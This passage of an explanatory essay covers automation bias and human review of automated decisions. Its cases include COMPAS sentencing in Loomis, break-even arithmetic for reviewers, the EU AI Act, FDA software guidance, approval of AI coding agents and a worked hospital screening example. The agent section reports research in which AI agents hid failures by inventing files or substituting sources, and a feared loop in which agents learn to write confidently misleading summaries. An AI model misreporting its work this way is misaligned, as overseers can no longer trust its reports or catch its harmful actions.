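The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.

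Permitted and prohibited uses of the score are hard to separate, because a judge who finds that someone cannot live safely in the community has nearly decided to imprison him. Whether the use was permitted then depends largely on whether the score determined that finding, and the main evidence is the judge's own account. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted this. Chief Justice Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard to verify from a transcript.

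The duty to give independent reasons is still useful. Kentucky's law made judges explain themselves when they departed from the recommendation, whereas a Wisconsin judge must justify the sentence even if she agrees with the score. However, a long criminal record will often give her another reason for the sentence, and nothing shows whether she thought of it before or after she saw the score.

The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and to carry five warnings:

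- The developer's trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
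- The developer designed it for corrections staff who decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), gives three reasons to doubt that these warnings will change how judges use the scores. First, the warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. Second, most judges lack the knowledge to work this out. Justice Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that even the Supreme Court "needed all the help it could get" to understand COMPAS. Third, official endorsements encourage judges to trust such tools, and a high score can anchor their judgment despite a warning.

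The comment makes a plausible argument but does not test the warnings on judges. Other evidence suggests that the content of a warning matters. In Detroit, a warning in capital letters on a face-recognition report did not prevent a wrongful arrest. Bernstein's mock jurors changed their verdicts when they learned how often the AI's alerts were false, though they were judging a radiologist and not using the AI themselves. A more useful warning for Loomis's judge would have included how many people in Wisconsin with the same scores reoffended, but nobody had completed the study needed to find that number.

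### When accountability improves checking

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people check a system more carefully if they expect to answer for their work. As in their earlier flight-simulator experiment, participants had an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not accountable.

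This may be harder to achieve with professionals. In the 1998 simulator study in which airline pilots responded to a false fire warning, making pilots accountable to the researchers had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Professionals may already feel accountable enough that an extra interview adds little. It is also possible that careful pilots are simply more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

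The effect of accountability depends on what people expect their audience to want. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people think most carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know and which cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to adopt that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defense.

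A compulsory system can easily produce defensive conformity, because the professional can infer from its output what answer her superiors expect. In the Chinese courts that Luo describes, for instance, a judge can avoid questions from court leadership by agreeing with the software. Reviewers who want a professional to check the system's output should also examine a sample of the decisions in which she agreed with it. They should ask what she looked at, preferably before anyone knows how the case turned out, since a bad outcome makes almost any decision look careless.

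### The institution that imposed the tool

An organization that requires its staff to use a system usually chooses the product and decides how much time they have for each case. It may also set the alert threshold and decide what happens to employees who disagree with the system. It should answer for those choices. The same principle applies to VioGén, whose rules let Spanish officers raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, so only the ministry can answer for a level that is too high. An officer can fairly answer for failing to raise a level that was plainly too low.

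In Loomis's case, the state had the most control over the tool but faced the fewest demands. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, and four years later the state had not completed a validation study. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wrote that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but its remedy was a warning to judges, who could not carry out a validation study themselves. Garrett and Monahan point out that American criminal justice more broadly lacks regulations on how to evaluate risk tools and how courts should review their use.

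If jurors are more forgiving of a radiologist who reviewed a scan twice, a hospital that uses AI to save reading time may increase her legal risk. Although she controls how carefully she reads, the hospital decides whether her schedule leaves time for a second look.

When many people share responsibility for a failure, each can blame the others. An organization can reduce this risk by naming, before anything goes wrong, the official who approved the system and has the power to withdraw it.

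The way regulators approve automation can also determine in advance who is at fault. Elish explains that US rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to take over properly, the equipment has not malfunctioned under those rules, so only the pilot is left to blame. A regulator could instead test pilots and autopilot together by putting ordinary crews in a simulator and measuring how many recover in the time allowed. If many competent crews fail, the people who designed and approved the handover should answer for it.

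## Does a human in the loop make the decision safe?

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. Regulators could test such an arrangement as they could test pilots and autopilots, by counting how many failures competent people catch. They usually rely on an argument instead:

1. The reviewer can recognize the system's errors.
2. She has the time and authority to correct them.
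3. She will keep both her attention and her skill.
4. She has reason to disagree when disagreement is warranted.

Therefore, her review reduces harm.

These premises resemble Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. But an overseer can meet all four conditions and still do damage by overturning correct answers. The conclusion therefore also requires that she correct more errors than she introduces.

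### The break-even point

Suppose that a system errs in a share *e* of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

In 10,000 cases, a system with a 5% error rate gives 500 wrong answers and 9,500 right ones. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 200, so her review reduces total errors only if she changes fewer than 200 of the right answers, or about 2.1%, to wrong ones. If the system's error rate is 1%, she fixes 40 errors and must change fewer than 40 of the 9,900 right answers, or about 0.4%, to wrong ones.

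Leaving a system's error in place and changing a right answer to a wrong one rarely do equal harm. If the first does *k* times as much harm as the second, the left side of the formula is multiplied by *k*. The table shows the largest share of right answers the reviewer can change to wrong ones before her review does more harm than good.

| System's error rate | Errors she corrects | Limit with equal costs | Limit if a system error costs ten times as much |
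|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A reviewer who changes 1% of right answers to wrong ones does more harm than good in both bottom rows if her errors and the system's are equally harmful. If a system error is ten times as harmful as one of hers, she does more good than harm when she catches 40% of system errors, and roughly as much good as harm when she catches only 10%.

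Review of yes-or-no decisions is easier to check, because every override either fixes an error or introduces one. If both errors are equally bad, review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. If the error fixed is ten times as bad as the error introduced, one right override in 11 is enough to break even. An organization can therefore judge its reviewers without knowing the system's error rate, as long as it can find out how the overridden cases turned out, which a bail court often can't do.

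Review also takes time. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases take 833 hours. If the reviewer fixes 40 errors but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, each net correction takes about 42 hours. That may be worthwhile for catching a missed cancer but not for catching a misfiled form.

### Can the reviewer recognize the errors?

When a system is more accurate than its reviewer, she will often be the one who is wrong when they disagree. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what this does to accuracy. They paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and in most conditions they also saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. In the second of two experiments, each participant judged 40 statements under five arrangements. The table shows the results for three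 of them and, for comparison, what the AI would score if it decided every case:

| Arrangement | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People decide, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The AI's advice improved people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, but they were still one point less accurate than the AI alone. (In the first experiment, people with the AI's advice scored 73.5%, about the same as the AI.) A study that compares professionals with and without AI can therefore show a clear benefit even if their review makes the AI's decisions worse.

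The AI erred in 26.7% of cases. If reviewers corrected 40% of those errors, they must have changed about 16% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones to end up a percentage point less accurate than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this to overconfidence. People gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but trusted their own impressions too much. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

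People did add something when the AI was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time. They would have done better to follow it whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. This suggests sending people only the uncertain cases, although nobody would then review the AI's confident errors. The arrangement worked because the researchers had adjusted the probabilities to match how often statements were true. If a new scanner or a change in patients upset that match in a hospital, the AI could start getting cases wrong and still decide them without human review.

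Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. With people deciding every case, predicted accuracy fell to 83.0%. Under the best division of labor, in which people decided 13.9% of cases, it was predicted to reach only 86.7%. The estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, but they might learn to defer more to a better system. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

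The best reply to this objection is that professionals often know things the system doesn't. The fact-checkers had little beyond a search engine, but a doctor has examined the patient, and a police officer has met the woman whose risk he is assessing. Recognizing the system's errors therefore depends more on having separate evidence than on being smarter than the system. A reviewer who has only the information given to the system has a much weaker case for overruling it.

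### Is there time, and who can stop the system?

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

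Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has pointed to the same shortage of time in commercial systems. He said of decisions to ban Gmail accounts that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Employers can give reviewers more time by hiring more of them or assigning each one fewer cases, though either choice reduces the savings that may have led them to buy the system. Authority is harder to supply because the power to correct individual decisions is separate from the power to withdraw the system. A reviewer who sees the same fault in ten cases may be able to correct all ten but not stop the system from repeating it. Someone has to collect the reviewers' corrections and have the authority to act on the pattern.

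### Will attention, skill and the will to disagree last?

People miss rare failures and lose skills they don't use, so a reviewer's early performance is a poor guide to her later performance. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases, and its reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones. In 10,000 cases she fixes 200 errors and introduces 95, leaving 395 errors instead of 500. Some years later the system errs in 1% of cases, and she catches only 20% of its errors but still changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones. In 10,000 cases she now fixes 20 errors and introduces 99, leaving 179 errors instead of 100.

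Her department would see errors fall from 395 to 179 and might conclude that the arrangement was working better than ever, even though there would have been 79 fewer errors without her review. If she deferred more, her rate of spoiled answers might fall too. If she approved everything, the review would do no direct harm, but it would still cost money and give people false reassurance.

Planted test cases and regular unaided practice can slow this decline or at least reveal it. The premise about attention and skill then holds only while the reviewer's employer pays for these measures, and is no longer an assumption about her character.

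A reviewer may also recognize an error and leave it uncorrected, because overriding a system can expose her to more blame than following it. She may even benefit from approving the output, as a programmer does when she wants to finish a task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who gains nothing if the output passes.

Rewarding disagreement can also lead to wrong overrides. Suppose a system errs in 1% of its decisions and a manager expects reviewers to override 5%. In 10,000 cases, reviewers who meet that target make 500 overrides, at least 400 of them wrong. A manager who wants independent reviewers should reward overrides that were right, or that proved unnecessary only because of facts nobody could have known, and should not set a target for the number of overrides.

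### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

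A trial by London's Metropolitan Police shows the value and limits of human review. Cameras scanned passers-by for faces on a watchlist, and officers judged each match before stopping anyone. In their 2019 independent report on the trial, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray analyzed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the people in the accepted matches disappeared into the crowd, and police stopped the other 22. The system had identified eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

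If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or about half. By the break-even formula, their review was clearly worthwhile, because the system was wrong so often that there were few correct matches for them to reject by mistake. But most of the people they stopped had still been misidentified. This supports Green's worry about legitimacy. Review helps most when a system is poor, which is also when an agency has the strongest reason not to use it.

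The best counterexample to his claim that people cannot do the job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault made their risk tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the fact-checkers, the staff had separate evidence in the caller's account and the family's records.

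A study in the same county tested whether people correct bias. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared how often Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The gap would have been 20 percentage points if staff had always followed the tool, but it was 9 points in their actual decisions. The smaller gap does not show that individual decisions were more accurate. Human discretion can also widen a gap, as it did among judges in Virginia.

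These results weaken Green's first claim but do not justify the policies he criticizes, since few of them require the conditions that helped in Allegheny. Defenders of human review can also reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A defendant may want a person to hear him out even if that person is no more accurate than a formula. This is a good reason to have a judge, but an agency that gives it should not also claim that the judge makes the decision safer.

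Under Green's alternative, a legislature may approve a tool on poor evidence. Approval before adoption also cannot catch a fault introduced by a later software update, so someone still has to monitor the system in use. Green seems right to demand evidence that a particular form of oversight works, but that evidence has to be renewed.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many tools for police, courts and hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

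Awareness alone may not prevent automation bias. Even physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically did worse when the advice contained planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act's focus on providers, because the bias also depends on design and context. For example, a software company that adds an on-screen warning still has no control over how many patients a hospital's doctors must see.

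Article 14 also says that overseers must be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate," to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or override its output. A rule that made a professional follow every recommendation would be hard to reconcile with this, but one that only made her look at the recommendation before deciding freely is easier to defend, since she could still disregard it. Both points are open to argument because of the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate."

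For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get through. But a close lookalike may fool both, so the real protection is smaller. If national or EU lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it.

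The organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

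These duties match the premises about knowledge, time and authority fairly well. However, neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch or how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A hospital could therefore fully document its training and staffing without knowing whether its overseers improve decisions.

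The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many police and court systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The regulation also relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. The Act originally required organizations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and they now have to support that understanding instead.

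### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether some medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on whether a human can review its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets an exemption that Congress created in 2016. Software for health professionals can qualify if, among other conditions, it is intended to let them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. This is meant to ensure that they do not "rely primarily" on a recommendation when they diagnose or treat a patient, according to wording reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

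Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images. Polyp detectors and mammography systems are therefore devices, no matter how well a doctor can check them. The test matters more for software such as a program that reads a patient's chart and recommends a drug.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces a further version from January 29. The earlier guidance expected software to offer a list of options. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The FDA also now considers urgency when testing whether independent review is possible. According to Covington's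 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software for time-critical decisions may fail that test, but the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

The rule on urgency reflects the fact that a reviewer without time is not much of a safeguard. But the test as a whole still concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not whether doctors actually review the basis for its recommendations or catch errors when they do. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues, for instance, checked a model's sources and still gave up some right answers. If software escapes device regulation because a doctor can check it, she has to catch some of the problems that a regulator would otherwise catch. That seems a reason to test first, with real users, how well doctors do this.

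### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, and may stop to ask its user for permission. The same user who wants the task done must then judge whether each step is safe. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue," in which people faced with repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

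Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. As with doctors and drug alerts, a high rate does not prove inattention, since most requests may be harmless. To measure fatigue, a researcher would have to plant harmful requests and see whether users approve more of them as a session goes on.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It is unknown whether they catch more harmful actions this way.

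Errors add up over a long task. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the user stops a share *c* of those, the chance that at least one gets through in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *c*))^*n*

If each action in a 50-action task has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one harmful action goes through is 39% without review, 26% if the user stops 40% of harmful actions, and 10% if she stops 80%. These figures assume that errors are independent. A moderately attentive person therefore seems to offer limited protection when she has to approve everything.

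It may be better for an agent to ask its user for approval less often. Suppose it takes 50 actions and only five are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. If the agent asks about only those five, the user can spend ten times as long on each in the same total time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting requests in this way, along with automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment and reviews of related changes in one batch. But the rules for which actions need approval have to be right, because the user won't review a harmful action that they leave out.

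A user can also approve a bad action because the agent has described it misleadingly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources. They recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw record of what it did. They also worry about a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to write confident summaries rather than ones that help people notice problems.

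The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorize, often faster than she can follow. That difference is real, but much of the paper's evidence on fatigue is self-reported by users, and nobody has yet measured the predicted feedback loop in a working product.

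Another objection is that better training will make agents safe enough to need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that people's approval is a poor guide to whether an action was sound. The break-even formula supports part of the objection. As agents make fewer errors, routine approval becomes harder to justify, because the harm from refusing harmless actions grows relative to the harm from the errors users prevent. Requiring approval for a payment or a deletion remains justified for longer, since one mistake there can do far more harm than many needless refusals.

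### A worked arrangement for a hospital department

In this invented example, six radiologists in a breast-screening department each read 5,000 mammograms a year, with one reader per examination. An AI system marks suspicious areas and recommends whether to recall the woman for more tests. Of the 30,000 women screened, 180 have cancer. The AI misses 18 of these cancers and recommends recall for 900 healthy women.

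The department requires each radiologist to consult the AI's recommendation, but she doesn't have to follow it. She first records her own opinion and marks anything suspicious. She sees the recommendation only after that, and then makes the final decision. If her decision differs from the recommendation, she gives a brief reason but doesn't need anyone's approval. Recording her opinion first lets the department see what the advice changed. A department with a second radiologist available could have that person settle disagreements between the first radiologist and the AI, without revealing which opinion was the AI's.

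At the end of the year, the department counts the overrides in both directions.

| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI advised no recall, radiologist recalled | 7 cancers found | 150 healthy women recalled |
| AI advised recall, radiologist did not | 600 healthy women spared | 4 cancers missed |

The radiologists found three more cancers and recalled 450 fewer healthy women than if they had followed the AI in every case, so their review helped however one weighs the two kinds of mistake. If they had missed nine cancers in the last row instead of four, they would have found two fewer cancers than the AI alone, while still recalling 450 fewer healthy women. Review would then be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were less than 225 times as bad as a needless recall, which few people would accept.

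Counts this small vary a good deal by chance, and some missed cancers are found only at the next screening. So about once a week, the department also mixes into each radiologist's ordinary work an old cancer case that the AI fails to mark. This measures how many of the AI's misses she catches when she does not expect a test.

To measure unaided skill, each radiologist reads 120 archived examinations without AI before the system arrives and a comparable set every six months afterwards. Sixty in each set contain cancer, so the six readers make 360 judgments on cancers each time. If they detect 80% at first, the standard error of a later change is about 3 points, treating the judgments as independent:

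√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 360) = 0.03

A fall of 10 points for the whole department would be hard to explain by chance. The standard error for one radiologist is about 7 points, so a single bad result is weak evidence about her skill. The department also compares her test results with the first opinions she records in daily work. If her first opinions get worse while her test results hold steady, she has probably kept the skill but is making less effort because she knows the AI's advice is coming.

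Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start adjusting their work to score well on the measure. The department therefore uses individual results to arrange practice and does not use them in appraisals or pay decisions.

Before the system goes into use, the hospital names the official who can suspend the requirement and writes down what would lead her to do so:

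- Unaided detection across the department falls 10 points below its starting level, without a fall in false alarms that would suggest the readers had only become more cautious.
- Over a full year, the radiologists' overrides lose more cancers than they find, and a review of the cases finds no better explanation than poor judgment.
- The supplier changes the software or the hospital changes its X-ray machines. The requirement then lapses until the AI has passed a fresh test on examinations with known outcomes.

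The hospital's response depends on the cause, but in either case a second radiologist reads every examination until the problem is solved. If the AI may be at fault, the hospital switches it off. If the AI is sound but the radiologists' skill has declined, switching it off would leave patients with weaker readers and no support. It therefore stays available as an optional check after both radiologists have recorded their opinions, and the first readers practice without it. The second readings add 30,000 a year, doubling the normal workload. A hospital that has dismissed its second readers cannot replace them at short notice, so it needs an agreement for replacements before it makes the AI compulsory.
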